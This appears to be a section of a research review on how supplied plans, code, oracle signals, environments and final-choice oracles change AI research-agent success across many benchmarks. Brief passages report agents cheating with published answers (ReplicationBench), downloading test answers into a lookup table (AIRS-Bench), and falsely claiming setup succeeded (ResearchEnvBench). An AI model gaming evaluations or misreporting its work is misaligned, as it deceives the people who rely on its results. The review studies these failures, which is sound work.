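The best agent in the main comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run and debug its own code. It solved 32.4% of the tasks without the knowledge and 34.3% with it, a difference of two tasks. The success rate rose in ten of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold and fell in seven, for an average gain of about 1.3 points. GPT-4o in OpenHands gained the most, going from 19.6% to 27.5%, and was the only model that searched the web for more details about the knowledge it had received. The smallest Llama model fell from 6.9% to 2.9% in OpenHands. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, did slightly worse with the knowledge in both of its scaffolds. These figures take the best of three runs for each task, which adds some noise to small differences.

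The knowledge also made programs more likely to crash, and the share that ran successfully fell in 14 of the 17 combinations. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. First, agents without the knowledge relied on basic libraries they knew well, but the experts named more specialised ones, whose functions the agents called incorrectly or invented. Second, agents without the knowledge wrote some programs that ran but did nothing useful, such as drawing an empty figure. The knowledge led them to attempt the real analysis, which was harder to get working. In the second case, a lower share of working programs is arguably progress.

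These are 2024 models, and current agents know far more libraries, so the size of the effect is out of date. But experts naturally write plans that an expert could carry out, and this can still cause problems when a tool is newer than the model's training data. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task that relies on a recent software module. Adding an article about the module, with usage examples, lowered one model's score from 0.10 to 0.06 and another's from 0.09 to 0.07. The differences are small, but there is no sign that the article helped.

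The main experiment tests hints in three formats: pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program), a plain-text description, or a short paper. The task comes from a public competition to train a small language model (GPT-2) as fast as possible, in which each record is published with its training code. The agent gets the previous record's code and has to match the next record's speed. Its score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers. If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes scores 0.5. The models used as agents date from early 2025.

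No agent averaged more than 0.2 without hints. With the simplest search method, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.40 with pseudocode, 0.22 with the text and 0.17 with the short paper. Adding the text to the pseudocode lowered its score from 0.40 to 0.27. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, but all three together helped it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that, with a single hint, it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. The three formats describe the same change, so they aren't doses in the sense above, but the experiment does show that the form of a plan can matter as much as its content.

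### Guidance at four levels in building a benchmark

The experiments so far supply parts of a coding plan or facts about tools. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study dated 30 October 2026, vary the experimental design instead, with much newer models. Their agent, which runs on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, has to build a benchmark for testing AI research agents. It writes ten tasks, gets feedback and revises them over ten rounds. A person guides it at one of four levels:

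- None: the agent gets general rules and chooses the subject itself.
- Coarse: one sentence states what the benchmark should target.
- Detailed proposal: a written specification covers what to measure and much of how to measure it, and comes with selected source material.
- Detailed proposal and execution: the person also inspects the results partway through and writes what to do next.

The main measure is other agents' score on the finished tasks, where a lower score means a harder benchmark. Because broken tasks could also produce low scores, the agent's own reference solution has to score at least 0.9 out of 1, and an AI judge checks every round on five criteria, including whether the tasks are correct and feasible and whether they measure what they are meant to. In one run, the hardest version so far failed the feasibility check, so the agent went back to an earlier version and eventually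 made a harder one that passed.

The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for a benchmark on whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the objection. The first two solvers gave the agent feedback while it worked, and the last two did not.

| Guidance | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Coarse | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
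| Detailed proposal | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

For the first three solvers, one sentence of guidance made almost no difference, while the detailed specification roughly halved the scores of two of them. Since the sentence is close to a supplied idea and the specification to a supplied plan, this is fairly direct evidence that a plan can help where an idea does not. The pattern is less clear for Claude Opus 5, the strongest solver, whose score fell by 15 points with the sentence and by another 17 with the specification. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the specification lowered its score only from 90.7 to 84.4, while Nemotron's fell from 75.4 to 52. Part of the added difficulty seems to disappear with a stronger model.

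Li and colleagues tested guidance during execution on a third benchmark, about bugs that make a training run worse without causing an error. After five rounds, Muse Spark 1.1 was still scoring above 92. The team then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, and the other was told to give the solver a job that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 88.1 on the unaided copy's benchmark and 64.2 on the guided copy's. Nemotron scored 83.8 and 48.8. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both copies had the same history, subject and source material, but it is a single split of one run.

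The other comparisons have more problems. The condition without guidance is one run on a subject that the agent picked, so the gain from guidance includes the effect of changing the subject. The detailed proposal also includes source material, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that material from the effect of the written plan. Muse Spark 1.1 both built the benchmarks and judged their quality. These problems probably don't fully explain the 40-point difference, at least for the solvers inside the loop, but its exact size isn't very reliable.

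### Why the gains were small

There are two main explanations for why hints added little in *RExBench* and *ScienceAgentBench*. The plan may not have been the bottleneck, because the agents already had a workable plan or couldn't have coded any plan correctly. Or the agents may follow somebody else's plan worse than their own, so a correct plan could help little even if their planning is weak.

The scores for individual tasks in *RExBench* are good evidence for the first explanation. In 118 of the 144 agent-task pairs (12 agents, 12 tasks), the agent never succeeded without hints. Step-by-step hints produced at least one success in only 20 of those 118. On two of the tasks, no agent succeeded at any hint level, not even the later ones with Claude Opus 4.5. The expert instructions also settle most of the experimental design before any hints are given, so there was less planning left to correct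 than in a real project.

Individual cases clearly support the second explanation. One *RExBench* task concerns how a model trained on the board game Othello represents the board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands solved it in every run with no hints or only the first level of hints, but in no run with both levels. The detailed hint told it to use an existing helper function, which it used incorrectly. With less guidance, it had written the same logic itself without trouble. The hint was correct, since Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task every time with it. The unfamiliar libraries in *ScienceAgentBench* involve the same mechanism. Habits from training may add to the problem, as Liu and colleagues suspect that they compete with written plans in software repair.

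To estimate how common this harm is, an experimenter can look at tasks that an agent already solves reliably, where a plan can't help. *RExBench* has six pairs in which the agent succeeded in all five unaided runs. With hints, success in these pairs fell from 30 of 30 runs to 23 of 30 at both hint levels. Some of that fall comes from selecting pairs with perfect scores, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% will often get five out of five and then do worse the next time. Using a fresh set of unaided runs as the baseline would remove this bias.

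On this evidence, the gains in *RExBench* were small mostly because the agents coded poorly, and to a lesser extent because they had trouble with other people's plans. The balance may be different for agents from 2026. The agent in *Aligning Autoresearch* could do the engineering but built easy benchmarks, and it gained a lot from a detailed design. Similarly, the agents used by Kirgis and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments competently, but on badly chosen data.

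Feedback on an agent's own attempt may also be easier to use than a plan written in advance, because the agent can keep an approach it is able to code. *RECODE-H* (2026) has 102 research-coding tasks with five levels of feedback over several turns, and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved substantially as the feedback became richer. But it doesn't compare feedback with a plan given at the start, and later feedback can leak more of the solution.

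A direct test would give the same agent three plans for each task, with the same number of coding steps for each plan. The first would be a plan the agent wrote in an earlier run, the second the expert's plan, and the third the expert's plan after the agent had rewritten it to use tools it knows. An expert would check that the rewrite left the design unchanged. If the agent did better with the rewritten plan than with the expert's original, the expert's way of implementing the design was causing it trouble. If the success rate was equally low with all three, the next step would be to supply working code.

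## Supplying working code and the information needed to write it

If an experimenter supplies all the code for an experiment, the agent only has to run it, so a success is little evidence of its coding ability. It is more informative to supply most of the code and let the agent write the rest. The experimenter can also leave the code to the agent and supply facts that make it easier to write, such as which lines need to change. Researchers have tried supplying partial code on research tasks, but the best evidence on supplying facts comes from software repair.

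### Removing functions from working experiments

*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) introduced a benchmark called AutoExperiment. Kim, Wilf and colleagues took the code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated, and checked that it still produced the published results. Then they removed the bodies of 85 important functions, which averaged 26 lines, so that calling one raised an error. The agent gets the paper with its numerical results removed, the remaining code, and the commands that run the experiments. It has to write the missing functions, run the commands and report the results. An attempt passes only if every number is within 5% of what the original code gives.

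The difficulty depends on how many functions are missing at once. The last column of the table is the square of the first, which is the expected pass rate with two missing functions if the agent's success on one were independent of its success on the other.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing | Two missing, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
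| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions missing, most models almost never passed. If we treat the table as an oracle substitution, supplying correct code for one of two missing functions raises the best models' pass rates from about 10% to about 35%. The comparison is approximate because the two columns use different sets of tasks.

Most of the drop is what we would expect if the agent succeeded or failed on each function independently. The actual rates are a little lower than that, but with at most 100 tasks per level, a gap of 4 points is about four tasks. The agent also had twice as much to write under the same limits of 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 per attempt, and the average number of experiments it had to get right rose from 6.1 to 8.7. So the agents were unreliable on each function, and there is little sign that combining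 functions is hard in itself.

With one function missing, GPT-4o passed almost as often without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), because it could often work out what the function should do from the code around it. With four functions missing, it failed completely without the paper. Kim and colleagues also marked by hand the passages that described each function. Supplying only those passages did not help significantly more than supplying the whole paper, so finding the right passage was probably not the main difficulty. The agents tended to imitate the style of the surrounding code more than they followed the text.

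AutoExperiment also gives some idea of how much it matters that an agent can test its code, which the agents in RExBench could not do. The first version of the code crashed 69.4% of the time, but the agent got it working again in 29.1% of runs and ended with correct code in 18.6%. Kim and colleagues compared the agent with a fixed sequence in which the model retrieves the relevant text and code, writes the function once and runs it. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the time under the fixed sequence and 35.3% when it could choose its own steps. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the difference was much smaller (27.8% against 33.3%).

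When the agent had five attempts per task and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed, GPT-4o's score rose from 35.3% to 48.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31.8% to 42.2%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the gain from a perfect judge choosing among the agent's attempts. When the model chose the best attempt, its score rose by only part of that amount.

If GPT-4o had the same 35.3% chance of solving every task, it would solve 89% of them within five attempts. It actually failed all five attempts on about half of the tasks, so most of its failures were not bad luck. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably pass far more often.

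### Correct answers to earlier steps

*SciCode* (2024) has 80 coding problems from the natural sciences and mathematics, based mainly on scripts that scientists use in their work. It splits them into 338 subproblems, with a median of three per problem and a maximum of 15. Later subproblems build on earlier ones, so an evaluator can run each step with either the gold solutions to the previous steps or the model's own. The difference between the two scores measures how much the model's earlier mistakes reduce its performance on later steps.

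A more accurate model loses much less by building on its own earlier steps. Suppose a problem has three steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. Given gold solutions to the first two steps, it completes the third 70% of the time. Building on its own work, it gets all three right only 34% of the time, so the gold solutions add 36 percentage points. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, the figures are 95% and 86%, a gain of 9 points.

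Models have improved a lot on such steps since the benchmark came out in July 2024. *BenchEvolver* (2026), which generates harder versions of existing tasks, started from 30 SciCode subproblems, of which its cheaper models had already saturated 27 and its frontier models 28. These subproblems are self-contained and come from a small development set, so they may be easier than average. Still, a comparison of gold and self-written steps using 2024 models is probably a poor guide to current models.

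Errors in SciCode are another reason for caution. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) argues that they made models look worse at scientific coding than they were. Tests that reject correct code can hide part of the gain from supplying a component, and a faulty gold solution could make that gain negative, as with OpenExempt.

### Five signals for software repair

*ORACLE-SWE* is a much more thorough experiment, but it studies software repair rather than research. Its 1,243 tasks come from SWE-bench-Verified, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench-Pro. Each task is a real request from an open-source project, usually to fix a bug. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Li and colleagues used SWE-agent, a simple scaffold with only a shell and a file editor, because more elaborate scaffolds might already supply some of the information they wanted to test.

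Every task comes with a gold patch (a reference change that resolves the request) and the hidden tests. From these, Li and colleagues extracted five kinds of information, which they call signals:

- Reproduction test: the tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, with their code and the command that runs them.
- Regression test: the tests that pass before the fix and have to keep passing, with their names and the command.
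- Edit location: the parts of the code that the gold patch changes, with file names and line numbers.
- Execution context: the chain of function calls that leads to the error, with 15 lines of code around each call.
- API usage: the function calls that the gold patch adds or changes, with their arguments and the definitions of the functions.

Regression tests and edit locations are easy to extract because they are already in the benchmark's files. The execution context takes more work. Li and colleagues ran the reproduction tests on the unfixed code and recorded the error trace, which lists the calls that were active when the program failed. Only 281 tasks gave a usable trace. In most of the others, the code ran but returned a wrong value, so the error occurred in the test and the trace didn't include the faulty code. For these tasks, they placed a recorder at the lines that the gold patch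 edits and logged the calls that led there, so the execution context also reveals the edit location.

API usage is hard to extract because many functions in a large project share a name. In Python, Li and colleagues found the right definition by running the code and tracking which lines executed after the call. Each signal took at most two hours to extract for a whole benchmark on one large machine. Oracles of this kind are quick to build when gold patches and tests already exist.

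The prompt presents each signal as a colleague's work. The edit locations are presented as the complete list of places to change, and the agent must edit all of them and nothing else. For API usage, the agent must use every listed call with exactly the same arguments. For reproduction tests, it must pass them all before submitting. These instructions rule out some valid fixes that differ from the gold patch.

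The rest of the instructions also changed with the signal. Without signals, the agent had to write its own script to reproduce the bug and think about unusual cases. With the reproduction tests alone, it had to run those tests and skip the regression tests to save time. Part of the gain from a signal could come from the changed workflow, though probably not a large part.

### Which signals helped most

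The table gives the share of tasks solved with one signal at a time. About two thirds of the tasks are bug fixes, a quarter are new features, and the rest are refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

| Signal supplied | Bug fix | New feature | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Regression test | 29.2% | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Edit location | 37.1% | 21.6% | 39.0% |
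| API usage | 37.7% | 21.2% | 50.0% |
| Execution context | 39.8% | 22.6% | 40.9% |
| Reproduction test | 67.3% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The reproduction test added 42 to 46 points on every type of task, and the regression test added the least. Only these two kept their rank across task types, although Li and colleagues say that the order of all five stays the same. API usage came second for refactoring, with a gain of nearly 22 points, and fourth for new features. The order of the middle three also differed between benchmarks. Edit location helped more than API usage on SWE-bench-Verified, but less on the two newer benchmarks.

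Li and colleagues looked into why API usage helped less on SWE-bench-Verified. In the 50 tasks they inspected, most calls were to basic built-in functions, and most of the rest were to popular libraries such as Django, which models already know well. Across the benchmarks, about 82% of the calls that weren't to built-in functions went to functions inside the project. Searching the project's code would therefore supply more API usage information than searching outside documentation.

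The agent's behaviour partly explains why the reproduction test helped so much more than the other signals. Without signals, the agent read 8.0 files per task and ran test commands 11.5 times. With the reproduction tests, it read 4.4 files and ran test commands 4.7 times. With the edit locations, it read only 4.0 files but made slightly more edits than without signals. It had the locations but still had to work out what the code was supposed to do, which the request often leaves vague.

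Results with error traces suggest the same conclusion. On SWE-bench-Live, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the tasks where it had an ordinary error trace and 39.9% of those where it had only the recorded chain of calls. An ordinary trace ends with a message that describes the error, such as "list index out of range". But the two figures come from different tasks, and bugs that crash a program may be easier to fix even without a trace.

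### Signals that overlap and signals that combine

The table shows success rates for some pairs of signals, whose gains did not simply add, with the execution context alone for comparison.

| Signals supplied | GPT-4o, SWE-bench-Verified | GPT-5, SWE-bench-Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| Context and regression test | 39.8% | 31.8% |
| Context and edit location | 44.0% | 34.1% |
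| Context and API usage | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Context and reproduction test | 64.9% | 79.1% |
| Edit location and regression test | 40.3% | 29.1% |
| Reproduction and regression tests | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Edit location and reproduction test | 64.9% | 80.0% |

For GPT-5 on SWE-bench-Pro, adding the edit location to the context gained only 2.4 points, which makes sense because both signals mainly help the agent find where to look. Adding API usage to the context gained 12.4 points because it provides a different kind of information.

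Edit locations and reproduction tests worked especially well together for GPT-5. In a rough calculation that assumes the regression tests add nothing, GPT-5 solved 29.1% of the tasks with the edit location, 56.8% with the reproduction test, and 80.0% with both. The separate gains would add up to the joint gain only if GPT-5 had solved about 6% of the tasks unaided (29.1 + 56.8 − 80.0). Its real baseline was very likely higher, so the joint gain probably exceeds the sum.

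The same calculation for GPT-4o on SWE-bench-Verified gives 34%. If GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than that unaided, which seems likely for a 2024 model in a simple scaffold, the two gains overlapped instead of reinforcing each other. Li and colleagues conclude that improving several signals together works better than improving one alone. The pairs support this, but a joint gain can exceed either single gain and still be smaller than their sum.

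Li and colleagues also added the signals one at a time, in two different orders, and success rose at every step in both. Computing Shapley values would have required testing all 32 combinations. With all five signals, success reached at least 97% in each of the four pairings of model and benchmark. One pairing used GPT-4o, so even a fairly old model could write the fix once it had all the information. Failures in software repair seem to come mostly from not knowing what to change and what the result should be, and much less from writing the code.

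An agent with all five signals knows which lines to edit, which functions to call with which arguments, and which tests to pass. That is close to having an incomplete copy of the gold patch, so the result does not mean a better search could bring an agent to 97%.

### Checking the result with weaker signals

The large gain from the reproduction test may suggest that the agent simply wrote code to satisfy the tests. Li and colleagues read 50 of the agent's patches and found none written to get around the tests. They also replaced the test code with a prose description, which cut the signal's contribution by only 4%, so the agent didn't depend on seeing the exact code. But the prose came from the gold tests and stated the correct behaviour, so it still leaked much of what the hidden tests would check.

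The most useful check was to replace the oracle with a stronger model, which had to find each signal itself and pass it to the weaker model. The check used 100 tasks from each benchmark. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the weaker model working alone.

| Signal from the stronger model | Verified | Live | Pro (Python) | Pro (Go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
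| Edit location | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| API usage | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Execution context | 14 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Reproduction test | 26 | 24 | 28 | 19 |

The order is broadly the same as with the oracle signals, with the reproduction test first and the regression test last on every benchmark. The differences among the other three are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, since a gain of about 10 points has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points.

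For the regression test, edit location and execution context, the gains from the stronger model are not far below the oracle gains. For the reproduction test, they are about half the oracle gains (19 to 28 points, against 42 to 46), which fits the finding that only 20.5% of the stronger model's tests fully reproduced the issue. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reproduction tests have the most room for improvement.

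The weaker model did better with the stronger model's tests than the stronger model did alone, although the total budget was the same. Of the 100 tasks on each benchmark, the two models together solved more than four that neither solved alone. Li and colleagues find this surprising and promising. Some of these extra solutions may be luck, because a third attempt of any kind would solve a few tasks that the first two missed.

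### What carries over to research code

In software repair, a hidden test defines the correct behaviour, and supplying a copy of that test helped more than any other signal. New research has no such test. In a replication of a finished paper, the nearest equivalent is the published number, but an agent given that number can report it without doing the work.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to replicate astrophysics papers with the target values removed from the text. In a comparison run with the values left in, some models, particularly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, tended to cheat or fall back on the published answers. The benchmark uses a language model to mask each paper and then a model to check the masked text for remaining values, which costs less than $5 per paper.

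A written specification is easier to supply than a test, and in software repair the prose version of the reproduction test worked almost as well as the test itself. But research papers already contain specifications, and agents don't always follow them. In one ReplicationBench task, an agent using OpenAI's o3 had to compute the "evidence", a quantity that statisticians use to compare models. The paper gives the equation, but the agent used a different one. AutoExperiment's hand-picked passages didn't help significantly either, which suggests the same problem. The prose in Li and colleagues' experiment was probably more effective because it covered only the required behaviour and came with an instruction to trust it.

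The signals that tell an agent where to work have equivalents in research code. The first level of hints in RExBench, which mostly pointed to the right functions and files, raised average success by about 7 points, similar to the 8 to 14 points from edit locations in software repair. The expert knowledge in ScienceAgentBench resembles the API usage signal, since it often named a library, but it added only about 1 point. One likely reason is that the experts often gave just a name, while Li and colleagues supplied the exact call and the function's definition.

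Finding a replacement for the reproduction test is harder. In competitive programming, an evaluator can check a fast program against a slow one that is obviously right. *BenchEvolver* notes that SciCode doesn't naturally allow this kind of check, and the same is true of most research code. A good agent can still confirm that its code reproduces a known baseline, or that a simulation gives the textbook answer in a simple case. These checks catch many errors but not all, as the tuned constant in the cosmology software showed.

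An experimenter could supply checks of this kind as an oracle. The gold code for a finished experiment produces intermediate values, such as the number of examples left after filtering or the baseline model's score. The agent would get these values as tests for the early steps, but not the final result or anything that reveals it. If success rose sharply, the agent's main weakness would be that it can't tell when its code is wrong. RExBench gives some reason to expect this, because the stronger models there often wrote code that ran normally but produced wrong numbers. A small gain would suggest that the main weakness is in the design or the final analysis.

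### The working environment as a supplied component

Research code also needs a working environment, meaning the right versions of libraries, GPU drivers and other software. Benchmarks for research agents usually supply one. AutoExperiment, for example, gives the agent a container in which the original code already runs. In effect, these experiments include an oracle for setup in both arms, so they can't show whether setup is a bottleneck.

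*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this stage alone. It uses 44 research repositories created since January 2024, most of which need a GPU and many of which support training on several. The agent starts with a nearly bare machine that has two GPUs and their drivers but no machine-learning libraries. It must install everything without changing the repository's files. Hidden checks then test whether the repository's main program runs on the CPU, whether the libraries can find the GPU, and whether the program runs on one GPU and on several. The checks skip any mode a repository doesn't support.

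| Agent | Runs on CPU | Finds the GPU | Runs on one GPU | Runs on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex | 58.6% | 79.5% | 44.2% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 55.2% | 90.9% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% | 93.2% | 41.9% | 37.5% |
| NexAU, DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 | 55.2% | 93.2% | 48.8% | 34.4% |

The agents usually got the GPU working, but the program ran on it less than half of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from components that the repository needs but doesn't clearly document. The sapiens repository, for example, depends on a library whose basic version installs and loads without errors, but the training program needs a version compiled for the exact GPU software on the machine. Two agents spent 10 to 12 minutes on this repository and installed more than 11 gigabytes of software, and both failed because they didn't have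 the compiled version. Extra effort didn't help much in general either. NexAU used about 20 times as many tokens as Codex and had the same success rate on several GPUs.

The agents also often misjudged whether they had finished. Each had to report which checks its environment would pass. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 wrongly claimed success 20 times, Claude Code with GLM-4.7 17 times, and NexAU 14 times. Codex did so only four times, mainly because it left a field blank when it was unsure. Wang and colleagues think the agents inferred success from clean installation logs without running the program.

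If setup came first in a series of independent stages and succeeded 45% of the time, a ready-made environment would multiply end-to-end success by about 2.2. An agent that solves 20% of tasks in a prepared container would solve 9% from a bare machine. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a real project. The agents in ResearchEnvBench stopped after 7 to 13 minutes on average, often without trying the program. An agent that went on to run experiments would see the program crash and could go back and fix the setup. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which used newer models, got their rented machines working.

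To measure the gain, an experimenter would run the same agent on the same research tasks twice, once on a bare machine and once in a prepared container. The gain would depend on the time limit. An hour lost to installation may not change the result when the limit is several days, but under AutoExperiment's 30-minute limit, installation could determine whether most attempts succeed.

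## Supplying hyperparameters and the choice of final result

An agent with working code still has to choose training hyperparameters and, if it has trained several versions of its model, which one to submit. Researchers have directly tested the effect of a perfect choice of submission, using the hidden test score as the oracle. Nobody seems to have run an equally clean experiment on hyperparameters, although a few studies come close.

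### Letting the hidden test score choose

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its model would have placed high enough among the human entries. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025), a study from Meta, used 22 of these competitions and allowed 24 hours and one GPU for each attempt. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1.

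Each agent searches over complete programs. It drafts a few, picks one, asks the language model to improve or debug it, and repeats. The agent can't see the test data, so it scores each program by cross-validation. It splits the training data into five parts, trains on four, scores the model on the fifth, and averages the results over the five ways of doing this. The search strategies differ in how they use this validation score:

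- Greedy search always works on the program with the highest score.
- Monte Carlo tree search sometimes goes back to programs that it has explored less.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, favours the better ones as parents, and can combine two of them.

When time runs out, every agent submits the program with the highest validation score. Toledo and colleagues replaced this choice with an oracle that picks the program with the highest test score. They also tried an oracle that uses test scores during both the search and the final choice. The table shows how much the medal rate rose with test scores used throughout, and how much of that rise came from the final choice alone.

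| Agent | Gain with test scores throughout | Share recovered by the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 9.4 points | All |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 points | All |
| Greedy search | 15 points | Over 60% |
| AIDE (an earlier greedy agent) | 16.6 points | Over 60% |

A perfect final choice added 9 to 13 points to the medal rates of all four agents, which were about 40% to 47% without it. The agents had therefore often found a medal-winning program but submitted a different one. Rewriting AIDE's prompts for drafting, improving and debugging raised its medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and replacing greedy search with tree search added only another point or two. Those gains were achieved in practice, whereas the full 9 to 13 points are out of reach because no agent can choose perfectly.

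Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to "systematic overfitting", meaning that the search finds programs that suit the validation data better than new data. They had some evidence for this, since the medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores kept rising over its 24-hour run, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. They recommended better ways of choosing the final program, and found that submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best one recovered about 10 points. The top programs by validation score also did better than the same number of random ones, so the validation scores were informative, though unreliable.

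### The best of n when all are equal

Part of the gain in such an experiment is luck, and that part can be large. Suppose an agent has trained several models and each would get exactly 80% of all possible questions right. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Suppose also that a medal requires a score above 82%. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the oracle's pick does as follows:

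| Number of models | Average score of the best | Chance that the best wins a medal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 6% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 25% |
| 20 | 82.4% | 69% |
| 100 | 83.2% | Over 99% |

With 20 models, choosing by test score raises the medal rate by 63 percentage points, even though the models are equally good. On a new test, the chosen model would average 80% again.

Gains from luck are smaller in practice because programs from one search resemble each other and answer the same test questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the models share three quarters of the chance variation, the best of 20 averages 81.2% and wins a medal about a quarter of the time. A larger test also reduces the gain from luck, since with 10,000 questions the standard deviation is only 0.4 points. It isn't clear how much of Toledo and colleagues' 9 to 13 points is luck, because they didn't split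 the test data into one part for picking and another for grading. Their gain from three submissions is uncertain for the same reason.

The same arithmetic applies to validation scores. The highest of 100 validation scores will usually be above the highest of 20, even if the agent has stopped improving. We would therefore expect a growing gap between validation and test scores from noise alone, so the gap doesn't show that the search has overfitted.

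### A different explanation for the same gap

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor built by a largely overlapping team at Meta. The system runs an evolutionary search for up to 72 hours, with eight agents working in parallel, each on its own GPU. The tests covered 30 MLE-bench competitions, mostly with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the model. The main measure is percentile rank, the system's position among the human competitors, where 100 is first place.

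In the older agents, each program splits the data in its own way and reports its own score. The new system uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, in which the researchers split the labelled data once. Agents train on 80% of it. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agents never see, and these scores guide the search. The last 10% is used only at the end, to choose which candidate to submit. The table compares average percentile ranks under the two procedures.

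| Time | Agents report their own scores | Hidden Consistent Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

When agents reported their own scores, performance stopped improving after the first day, much as Toledo and colleagues had found. With the new procedure it kept improving. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than the table implies, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.)

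Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that evaluation noise caused the earlier decline, and that the agents had not overfitted in the sense of memorising the validation data. They compared two ways to choose the submission, one using the scores that guided the search and the other using the untouched 10%. Test performance improved steadily with both, and the difference between them was marginal. If the search had overfitted, choosing with its own scores should have done worse and worse over time, and choosing with the untouched 10% should have done clearly better.

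One of their examples shows how noise can make a longer search worse. An agent was working on a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its program stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned an error of exactly zero whatever the model predicted. The search then treated this program as perfect. If 1% of programs contain a bug like this, a search through 50 programs has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a search through 150 has a 78% chance. The agent will submit such a program even if it writes better ones later, so performance falls as the search gets longer, even though no model has memorised anything.

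The early results fit this explanation too. Overfitting to validation data should increase as the search continues, but the gap between the two procedures was already 16.5 points after three hours. It was 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, and the standard errors are large enough that the gap may not have changed.

I think noise is the better explanation, but the experiment doesn't fully establish this. The new procedure fixes the data split, hides the labels, takes scoring away from the agent and reserves data for the final choice, all at once. The two ways to choose were compared only under this procedure. The comparison therefore shows that overfitting is minor once evaluation is sound, but it is weaker evidence about the old agents, which could see the validation labels. Cross-validation also trains each model five times, which may have left the old procedure with less time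 to search.

Toledo and colleagues' measurement doesn't depend on which explanation is right. An oracle that picks by test score bypasses overfitting, bugs and unlucky data splits, and also benefits from lucky test scores, so its gain can't be used to identify the cause. But the explanation matters for choosing a fix. If overfitting were the cause, making the final choice with fresh data should have helped, but it made little difference. Scoring every program in the same way, outside the agent's control, seems to have been what helped.

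With the new procedure, using an oracle to choose the final submission added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72, and some of that gain is presumably luck. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro added 9.7 points at 24 hours. The choice of submission is probably no longer the bottleneck in this system, at least on competitions of this kind. It can still be a problem elsewhere. The company Bespoke Labs plots hidden test scores alongside validation scores in its own benchmark, and in one run by the much newer Claude Fable 5.1, the hidden score drops after the agent switches to a submission with a better validation score.

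Choosing programs by their hidden test scores can also favor one that doesn't solve the task as intended. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. On a task about financial questions, the agent had downloaded the test answers from a public repository and built a lookup table. That program scored a perfect 1.0 against a published best of 0.78, so an oracle that chooses by test score would select it.

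### Search strategies with the same rule for the final choice

Even the best possible choice is limited by what the search has found, so the search strategy may matter too. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as improving a method's robustness or privacy. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 experiments per run. For every agent, the benchmark itself picked the program with the best validation score and tested it once. Differences between the agents should therefore come mostly from how they decided what to try next.

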